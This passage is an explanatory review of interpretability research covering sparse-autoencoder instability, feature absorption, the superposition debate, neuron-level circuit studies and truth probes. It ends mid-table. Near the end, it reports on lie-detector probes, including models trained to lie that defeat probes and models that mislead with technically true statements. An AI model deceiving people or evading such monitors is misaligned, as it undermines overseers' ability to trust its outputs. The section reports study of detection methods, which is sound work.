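If an autoencoder finds the network's own features, a second one trained from a different random seed should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30 per cent of 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B were shared across seeds. Leask and colleagues found 94 per cent agreement between two much smaller autoencoders. The studies differ in design, model and autoencoder size, so neither figure is a general rate.

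Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the seed, to see which latents reappeared. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction whose overlap with it was at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none.

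The unstable latents mattered less than the stable ones. Removing them changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions only slightly, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Most responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Yet the unstable directions from different runs lay in much the same subspace, so each run had apparently recovered the same subspace with a different set of axes. An accurate description of an unstable latent from one run may therefore not apply to any latent in the next.

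Stability across runs alone doesn't show that researchers have identified the true direction (level 3). All the runs minimise the same loss, so they can all arrive at the same wrong direction.

### Absorption and splitting

One such mistake is absorption. Suppose "begins with S" lies along (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" along (0, 1), so the word "short" gives (1, 1) and other words beginning with S give (1, 0). An autoencoder could keep one latent for each feature, or it could use this alternative:

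- The first latent reads along (1, −1), which makes it silent on "short", and adds (1, 0).
- The second latent reads along (0, 1) and adds (1, 1).

Both versions reconstruct every word exactly. For "short", the penalty is 2λ in the first version and 1.41λ in the second, where 1.41 is the length of the vector (1, 1). The penalty therefore favours a "begins with S" latent that fails to activate on a word beginning with S.

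Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and colleagues found feature absorption in Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", and a latent for the word itself carried the first-letter information instead. Average absorption rates across many dictionaries reached about 0.35, though this figure depends on thresholds the researchers set by hand and covers only first-letter spelling. A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own. In one comparison, it cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by two percentage points.

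Absorption makes an inactive latent hard to interpret. For example, Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, but if one of these is inactive, the model may still be representing deception through a more specific latent.

Feature splitting occurs when a sparse autoencoder represents one feature with several latents. Makelov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional data from two clusters, which they counted as two features. A dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two. A larger dictionary can therefore seem to show more detail in the network when it has only divided the same features among more latents. A dictionary that is too small can make the opposite error and merge features that often appear together.

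Neither absorption nor splitting is evidence against superposition. The two directions in the spelling example are at right angles, so the sparsity penalty can cause absorption even in a layer without superposition.

### Unexplained error and curved features

Making the dictionary larger reduces the reconstruction error, but slowly. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted to one layer of Gemma 2 9B. For n latents, the unexplained share of the variance is

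0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317).

This gives 31 per cent for 16,384 latents and 22 per cent for a million. The floor of about 19 per cent is an extrapolation, so a different method might get below it. A linear map could predict part of the error from the activation vector, so the error isn't just noise. It can also matter for behaviour, as Marks and colleagues found when removing the residual-stream errors from a circuit built from latents severely disrupted the circuit. These dictionaries only approximately reach level 4, where a reconstruction can replace the activations.

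The share of variance is also a poor guide to importance. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary autoencoder that assigned 593 latents to a cluster around a high-variance direction, although changing that direction barely affected the model's output after the first token. An autoencoder trained partly to preserve the output assigned two latents to the cluster.

Some quantities don't fit a description that gives each feature a single direction. In another 2025 study, Engels and colleagues found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles in several language models. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing only the activations in the circle's plane produced most of the effect that changing the whole layer had on the answers. This is evidence that the models use the plane to produce their answers, but it doesn't show that they compute with the circle. The circle could also come from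 compressing correlated one-dimensional features, as in the months experiment of Prieto and colleagues.

A sparse autoencoder tends to split a circle into separate latents. The seven days of the week, placed on a circle of radius 1, need only two coordinates. A code with one latent per day has a sparsity penalty of λ for each day, while a code with latents along the positive and negative axes has a penalty between λ and 1.41λ. The code with one latent per day is therefore sparser, even though it hides the order of the days.

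Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case in a language model that counts characters. The model represents the count on a curve, which it manipulates as it works, and the latents divide the curve into separate ranges. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) used five autoencoder designs on Llama-3.1-8B and found similar local detectors. Most of the autoencoders represented calendar years with some latents for the decade and others for the last digit. A correct label for one of these latents can therefore describe only a small part of what the network represents.

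### Similarities between networks

Comparing latents can also reveal features that two networks share but combine differently in their neurons. If each neuron in one network carries a single feature and each neuron in the other mixes three equally, the best match between neurons has a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58.

In October 2025, Longon, Klindt and Khosla tested whether separating superposed features raises the measured similarity between networks, in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. They first trained pairs of toy models on 64 known features. When the models had 16 or 32 neurons, their latents matched much better than their neurons did. With eight neurons, the latents matched worse than the neurons, perhaps because the two models had kept different features.

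They then compared pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. In one design, the latents matched better than the neurons in both layers tested. In the other, the latents matched better in the deep layer but worse in the intermediate one. Latents also improved predictions of human brain activity. In the person whose results they report in detail, the improvement was 13.9 per cent for one classifier and 3.5 per cent for the other.

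Latents can match across separately trained networks better than neurons do, even though two autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different latents. Neurons match poorly, so even an imperfect dictionary can improve on them. The results suggest that networks share structure that isn't visible in their neurons. They are less conclusive about superposition, since nobody knows the true features of the image classifiers. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may have constructed new representations. Both autoencoders in a pair also trained on the same images, so some of the agreement may come from the images.

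### Why a sparse direction may not be a unit the network uses

The training loss favors sparse descriptions of the activations, regardless of how later layers use them. If a layer represents French along (1, 0) and dogs along (0, 1), a passage with both features at strength 1 has a sparsity penalty of 2λ when each feature has its own latent, but only 1.41λ with a single latent along (0.71, 0.71). Training may therefore add the combined latent if French passages about dogs are common.

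This latent would pass most of the tests above. Its label, "French text about dogs", would be accurate, and it would probably reappear with other seeds. Strengthening it would produce French text about dogs, because doing so raises both features at once. Yet the later layers might use the French and dog features separately and never use the combination. A successful intervention shows that a direction affects behaviour, but so would any direction that overlaps enough with the ones the network uses.

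Leask and colleagues found signs that the directions a sparse autoencoder learns from GPT-2 can be combinations of smaller pieces. They trained a second autoencoder on the first one's 49,152 directions, and it explained 55 per cent of their variance using about four of its own latents for each direction. They didn't test whether the network uses the smaller pieces. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's dictionary of directions is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features a model uses.

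To find the units a network actually uses, researchers must follow a latent into the later layers and predict the results of new interventions, which is level 6. Shi and colleagues describe a preliminary attempt from May 2026, using latents from a related method that imitates a network's computation as well as its activations. A language model had to pick which of three to five similar latents would steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each latent most strongly. It scored 0.355 when it also saw the outputs each latent promotes and its connections to later latents.

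## Evidence from single neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. If neurons can be interpreted directly, a second network isn't needed to interpret them. Elhage and colleagues described two opposing pressures on features. The nonlinear function encourages features to align with neurons, while superposition pushes them out of alignment. For several years, most of the field assumed that superposition was the stronger pressure. In 2026, several groups returned to studying individual neurons, and a researcher who had helped make the original case for superposition withdrew it.

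### The cat-and-car neuron

The original example of a polysemantic neuron comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier and the first network that researchers tried to analyze neuron by neuron. Neuron 55 in layer 4e, one of the later layers, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it in 2020, and it became the standard example. Polysemantic neurons were a serious obstacle because researchers couldn't follow a circuit through neurons they couldn't interpret, as *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) explains.

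*What are polysemantic neurons* reports that experiments on neurons of this kind found responses only to cats and cars. It considers whether such a neuron might detect a property that cats and cars share, such as "sleekness", but a sleekness detector should also respond to snakes and ferrets.

In October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reversed the 2020 reading in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, but called the new view a working hypothesis. Gao (2026) describes the new reading in *推翻一切！*, an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. On this reading, neuron 55 detects V shapes. The pointed face of a fox, a burst of flame and the spreading jets of a fireboat all raise its activation, while round things such as balls and wheels lower it.

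The two readings come from different methods. The older method, feature visualisation, starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the neuron's activation is as high as possible. ImageNet, the training set, is full of cats and dogs, so the optimised images tended to contain whiskers and fur whether or not these were needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team constrained the optimisation to stay close to the activations that real photographs produce. They also studied what suppresses the neuron most, which the earlier work had neglected.

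The disagreement is partly factual, and that part is easy to settle because anyone can run InceptionV1 on images of V-shaped objects that are neither cats nor cars. If the neuron responds to them about as strongly as to a cat's face, "V shape" is a good description. If it responds much more weakly, V shapes explain only part of its response. The description also has to account for the neuron's response to cat legs.

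### The car-to-dog circuit

A neuron with two meanings is weak evidence of superposition, as the first section explained. The car-to-dog circuit seemed to be better evidence because it involved several neurons. A car feature in one layer appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. Olah and Cammarata inferred that the network stored the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, and that later neurons recovered it. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, so the two features would rarely interfere with each other.

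That interpretation requires a later part of the network to read the combination. Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination", and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. According to Gao, the team used AI agents to trace the circuit and cut individual connections. The team concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical. Optimised images for these neurons had drifted towards dogs because the training data contains far more dogs than cars. The car signal passes through the neurons and later separates into circuits for cars and for dogs.

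Removing the neurons' response to cars should harm the recognition of cars from every angle if the neurons store "car", but mostly from the front if they detect front views. The new account is better supported because it draws on experiments that cut connections, while the old one rested largely on what the neurons looked like. But one mistaken example doesn't show that superposition is absent elsewhere, and the toy models of Elhage and colleagues never depended on that example.

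### Retraining InceptionV1

The essay's more general evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture that made the later layers overflow. In a version with later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

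That result alone is less surprising than it sounds, because the original last layer has 1,024 neurons and the network sorts images into 1,000 classes, so there is no obvious shortage of neurons. A more informative experiment varied the size of the network over a 300-fold range. Cammarata found that neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars. If networks pack unrelated features together when they have too few neurons, the smallest networks should instead have had the neurons that were hardest to interpret.

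A toy model can't show this behaviour if its features aren't similar to one another. The networks in Elhage and colleagues' experiments mostly either stored a feature or dropped it, because there was no broader feature that could partly replace several narrower ones. Real images contain many such broader features. The weak point is the measurement, since "easily interpretable" is a judgement, and the previous section showed that labels can score well even on networks that have learned nothing.

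### Language models and related offshoots

In 2023, attempts to interpret individual neurons in language models had little success. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI used one language model to explain the neurons of another, and by its most generous measure about 1.7 per cent of them were interpretable. In a separate study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

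Cammarata now gives very different figures for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Neurons in models of this type can have negative as well as positive activations, so the audit counts each sign, or pole, separately. Roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says that the percentages depend on how far the audits extend into weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated because the audit looked only at the preceding text and missed that the next word was "boat".

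Counting by pole may also reveal less superposition than counting by neuron would. The smallest example in the theory section stored French and dogs in one dimension by giving them opposite signs. This is superposition in its simplest form, but both poles would pass the audit because each has only one job. The audit would need to report how often the two poles of a neuron are related.

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain neurons that respond to several features. During training, a neuron acquires new uses while keeping its old ones. One neuron first detected the sound "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Gao describes a neuron in a vision model that first responded to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli.

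This differs from the incidental polysemanticity described by Lecomte and colleagues, where two features share a neuron because both happened to start out strongest there. Features that share a neuron by chance would be unrelated, but they should be related if one use grew from another. A person can connect almost any two things in four steps, so a plausible chain found afterwards proves little. Checkpoints saved during training are better evidence because they show whether each use appeared after the one it supposedly grew from. Cammarata says the pattern has held wherever the team has watched neurons grow.

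Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome, so results from other groups carry extra weight. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Small circuits made of neurons

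One such result came out months before the essay, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. The model receives the beginning of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should assign a higher value to "have" than to "has". Its score is the difference between the two values.

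Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this score, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns. They kept the top-ranked ones and fixed all the others at their average activations. On 40 new pairs per pattern, they then measured

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the full model − score with nothing),

where "with nothing" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. If the full model scores 4, the model with nothing 0 and the circuit 3.8, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also removed the circuit and kept the rest, which should bring the score close to that of the model with nothing.

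The circuits came close to perfect on both tests with about 200 neurons, where the same neuron at two different words counts as two. The whole model has about 459,000 neurons. Circuits built from the latents of sparse autoencoders were no smaller for the same faithfulness. On a task that requires finding a city's state and then that state's capital, small groups of neurons carried the separate steps, and changing them changed the answer.

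Earlier comparisons used the output of the feed-forward block, after the network compresses the neurons' activations back into the residual stream, which partly explains why they favoured autoencoders. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before that step, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. This fits the first section's distinction between neurons, which have privileged axes, and the residual stream, which doesn't.

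A small circuit may still be hard to interpret. Each of the 200 neurons might have unrelated functions in other texts, and a single feature spread across 200 neurons would give a circuit of the same size. But the study does remove one reason for preferring autoencoders, the concern that circuits made of neurons would be unmanageably large.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested the essay's claims more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the team set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

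Tigges and colleagues then sorted each neuron's strong activations into "modes", according to which earlier neurons had caused them and how later neurons used the result. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all the causal effect. Others had a few modes. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers state that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

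Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is easy because random text rarely mentions a specific subject such as Colorado. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that the procedure could have undone. For strong activations only, this comes close to level 4 on the scale in the first section, where a reconstruction can replace the original activations.

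The 92.2 per cent figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through every neuron. The study allowed loss to rise by up to 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the number of neurons needed still rose, because the larger models have so many more.

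| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers and needs about 4,600 neurons per layer for every token. Anyone following one prediction in full would have a lot to read, even if every neuron had a clear label.

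The replication also found that the original figure depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because every token passes through it. If one includes that expert, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule. The model needs 12 per cent if one ranks all the active neurons together.

Sorting by the router may also make expert neurons look more selective, since a neuron that receives only tokens of a certain kind will seem selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The study didn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

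None of this contradicts the claim that each neuron has one main function, despite the replication's title, because the replication measures how many neurons a model uses, not what each one represents. The same researchers plan a labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure directly.

### What a neuron adds

Most older studies described a neuron by the texts that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined the neuron's effect instead. Whenever a transformer neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with a tool called the J-lens, and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

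One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the output "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. An automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John.

In about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This low rate can't be explained by unrelated features seldom being active together, because a neuron's output vector is fixed. If that vector combined "cat" and "car", the neuron would add both every time it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. The finding suggests that neurons rarely combine unrelated concepts in this way, at least among concepts that the J-lens can detect.

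Shone and Dunlap also examined how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, which agrees with earlier findings that facts are spread across neurons. However, the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by their apparent meaning and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

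### Superposition in the residual stream

A network with readable neurons can still have superposition elsewhere. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons for each dimension. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, the neurons' output vectors would have to overlap.

Because of this difference, Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons of a typical well-trained transformer near its full capacity. Superposition here means only the storage of extra features along nearly orthogonal directions. The claim doesn't apply to a network with spare capacity, because such a network needs no compression anywhere.

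The first of four reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. Suppose that 4,096 neurons serve a million features, and that each feature activates its own random group of six. When 32 features are active, about 188 neurons fire. The chance that these include at least three of an inactive feature's six neurons is about 0.17 per cent, so about 1,700 inactive features would appear at half strength or more, alongside the 32 active ones. If the results go back into a residual stream that already has interference, the next layer starts from a worse signal.

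A stricter threshold, requiring five of the six neurons to fire, would cut the 1,700 false readings to about one. But a threshold is a nonlinear step, which the network needs neurons to perform, so the correction uses neurons that sharing was meant to save. This is relevant to another of Linsefors's reasons, that error correction is probably not worthwhile. The constructions in the theory section prove that correction is possible, and the small network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim learned to compute with shared neurons, but whether correction is worthwhile in a large model remains an open question. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* suggests error correction as a possible explanation for the plateaus in GPT-2 mentioned in the theory section. If confirmed, this would be evidence against Linsefors's view.

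Linsefors also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. The remaining reason draws on *Interpreting LM Parameters*, a Goodfire study that introduces adversarial parameter decomposition. This method splits a model's weights into simple parts, few of which are needed for any one input. Linsefors points out that it found fewer active parts in the feed-forward blocks than there are neurons. This implies that the parts did not need to share neurons, unless the method missed rare parts, in which case the count is too low to support the argument.

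*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), also from Anthropic, still starts from the older view that neurons are polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features depending on context. The paper raises a second problem, which would remain even if Linsefors and Cammarata were right. Because features communicate through the narrow residual stream, two that never interact in practice can still have a large weight between them. Reading a network's weights therefore wouldn't reveal its mechanism, even with every neuron correctly labelled.

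### Where the sides disagree

Some of the dispute is about what counts as one concept. *Polysemanticity is a misnomer* gives the example of a culture with separate concepts for a pedestrian gate and a vehicle gate, whose members might find the English word "gate" polysemantic. The John neuron has two meanings if judged by its inputs but only one if judged by its output. Tigges and colleagues sort activations by their role in the computation, which avoids part of this problem, but they still have to decide when two roles differ.

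The word "superposition" causes a similar problem. Take a layer with two neurons, one for V shapes and one for fur. A cat's face gives (1, 1), the front of a car (1, 0) and a round-faced dog (0, 1). If a picture contains only one of them, simple decoders can recover all three:

cat = ReLU(x + y − 1), car = ReLU(x − y), dog = ReLU(y − x).

The layer holds three recoverable features in two dimensions, and the cat's direction overlaps with the other two. This can count as superposition by the definition of Prieto and colleagues, although each neuron has one clear meaning. It doesn't count for Linsefors, because the overlapping directions are 45 degrees apart, far from orthogonal. Cammarata's essay denies something different, arbitrary packing, where a network puts unrelated things together only because they don't interfere, so a researcher who knows one of a neuron's uses can infer nothing about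 the others.

The evidence so far suggests that trained networks pack features less arbitrarily than most researchers believed in 2023, though the question is still open. A good test would give raters pairs of topics, some from the same neuron and some from two different neurons, without saying which is which. If raters can't tell the two kinds of pairs apart, then observers are reading in the apparent relation between a neuron's topics.

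Researchers also disagree about how much readable neurons would help. *MIT Technology Review* collected reactions to the essay in October 2026, and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises them. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it misleads the public about the state of the field, and estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 per cent of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

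Potts's word "hunch" fairly described much of the essay when it appeared, but the November studies have since tested parts of it with interventions. Hilton's objection still holds. Someone who has labelled both neurons in the two-neuron layer doesn't know that the network recognises cats until they find out how later layers combine the two. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. With 286,000 neurons in use for a single token, explaining a large model may mostly mean explaining how its neurons combine.

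## Evidence from probes and interventions

A researcher with a specific question about a network, such as whether its activations distinguish true statements from false ones, can train a probe to read the answer from the activations, or change the activations or weights and see what happens to the output. Neither method requires labeling the neurons first.

### How a probe is trained and checked

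Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow the usual procedure. They give a language model sentences labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the activation vector h at the last token, where attention can bring together information from the whole sentence. They subtract the average vector μ and look for the direction w that makes

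probability of "true" = 1/(1 + exp(−w·(h − μ)))

match the labels as closely as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed. They then score the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on, using a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a random true statement gets a higher reading than a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round scores 0.

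A high probe score is evidence that the activations contain information that separates the two labels, which is a claim at level 1 or 2 of the scale in the first section. It doesn't show that later layers use this information, because the probe is a separate program and the network never receives its output.

A flexible probe may also have memorised the labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. Suppose a probe reads each word's part of speech from the activations. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always have tag 7. The network can't have learned these tags, so the probe can do well only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a probe scored 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random tags, its selectivity would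 be only five points, and the 97 per cent would be weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech.

Control tasks don't rule out every other explanation, so researchers also run the same probe on an untrained network. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for true statements about animals on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

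Another check is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for probes that read which capabilities a user's request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right 94 per cent of the time, and a classifier that used only which words the request contained was right 83 per cent of the time. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the figures fell to 60 and 39 per cent. The activations therefore contained information beyond vocabulary, but the 94 per cent accuracy on ordinary requests overstated how well the probe worked.

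### What a linear probe can miss

A low score from a linear probe can also mislead, as the one-dimensional example in the theory section showed. The Othello network is an example from a trained model.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this network, a transformer, in 2022 on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong on more than 20 per cent of squares. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained copy of the network. Nanda and colleagues later got linear probes to work by labelling pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white (see the first section).

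A little arithmetic shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let x be 1 if a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The piece's colour is then xt, with 1 for black and −1 for white. If all four combinations are equally common, the colour is uncorrelated with both x and t, so no weighted sum of the two predicts it better than a constant does. But xt also equals

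ReLU(x + t) + ReLU(−x − t) − 1,

so a probe with two hidden neurons can recover the colour exactly.

A probe may compute something that the network never computed. A more powerful probe is less likely to miss a feature but more likely to construct one, and we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the probe found the feature in the network or constructed it.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and tested them on topics left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes on LLaMA 30b. Accuracy on unseen topics ranged from 69 to 97 per cent. They then negated some of the test sentences, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

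| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, after training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 56 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 52 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong on a negated sentence whenever it was right on the original, so it would score about 0.18. The probes trained without negations scored between 0.18 and chance, and those trained with some negations did only slightly better than chance. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences.

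Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It gives the probe pairs consisting of a sentence and its negation, and trains its two outputs, p⁺ and p⁻, to minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term of the loss penalizes the two probabilities for not adding up to 1, and the second penalizes an output of 0.5 for both. A probe can reduce this loss to zero by outputting 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it, which is right half the time. The probes on the last layer did nearly that, averaging 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, and their accuracy was 55 per cent. Burns and colleagues had rescaled the activations to hide the grammatical difference, but this didn't prevent the result.

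Better training data might fix both failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann raise a problem that more data of the same kind can't solve. A probe learns to predict labels, and people can only label statements whose truth they are sure of. For these statements, "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed" and with "true and easy to verify online". Dropping the labels and requiring only that probabilities add up to 1 doesn't help, because the probability that a claim is true and commonly believed also adds up to 1 with the probability that it isn't.

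Newer probes do better on negation. Bao and colleagues trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that the weaker models' representations were at fault, not the probes. However, they set a low standard for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5.

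Poulis and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it scored the false statement higher in nearly every true-false pair. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe did well on both kinds of statement. Early layers can't explain the failure in LLaMA 30b, where the probes read some of the last layers, so the difference between models probably matters there.

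Poulis and colleagues found counting harder to probe. They used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. One trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was there but along a different direction. Probes for arithmetic also got much worse when a sum had more than one operation. The direction also depended on the wording of the prompt. For simple facts, the direction found when the model merely read a statement was almost at right angles to the one found when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct.

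Poulis and colleagues didn't measure whether the models could answer the harder questions themselves, so some of the failures may have occurred because the models couldn't work out the answers. The phrase "the truth direction" is still misleading, since each direction is specific to a layer, prompt and type of statement. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) adds the kind of truth to this list and tests definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics separately.

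### From truth probes to lie detectors

Researchers would like to use such probes to detect when a model's output contradicts its internal information. *Did You Lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested two probes and a classifier based on output probabilities. The detectors' median balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to lies and honest answers, was between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt told models to lie, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on 13 models trained to lie for the study. One probe worked well on a certain kind of lie when prompts produced it but failed when training did, so the training itself seems to have defeated the probe.

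A language model given the lying models' written reasoning did much better, scoring 0.82. The comparison favours this method, because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify that the 13 models were lying. This circularity is hard to avoid, since testing a lie detector requires a proven lie, and proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires a kind of lie detection.

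Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that deception probes can also raise false alarms by reacting to villainous characters or high-stakes vocabulary in honest text. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably mislead with statements that aren't false, which even a perfect probe for falsehood would not flag.

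### Hidden factual knowledge

A probe may also read the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues turn this into a definition of knowing. Take a question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and let S be any method of scoring answers with information from the model. The degree of knowledge is

K = (number of correct–wrong pairs in which S ranks the correct answer higher) / (number of pairs).

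The full definition averages K over every way of phrasing the question, though the experiments used only one phrasing per question. If K equals 1, the model counts as knowing the fact perfectly according to S. A model has hidden knowledge if some score that uses its internal computations gives a clearly higher average K than every score based only on its output probabilities.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The first two candidates were correct.

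| Score from Gemma 2 9B | Volvo Buses | Volvo | BMW | BMW Group | BMW engines | Stellantis | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
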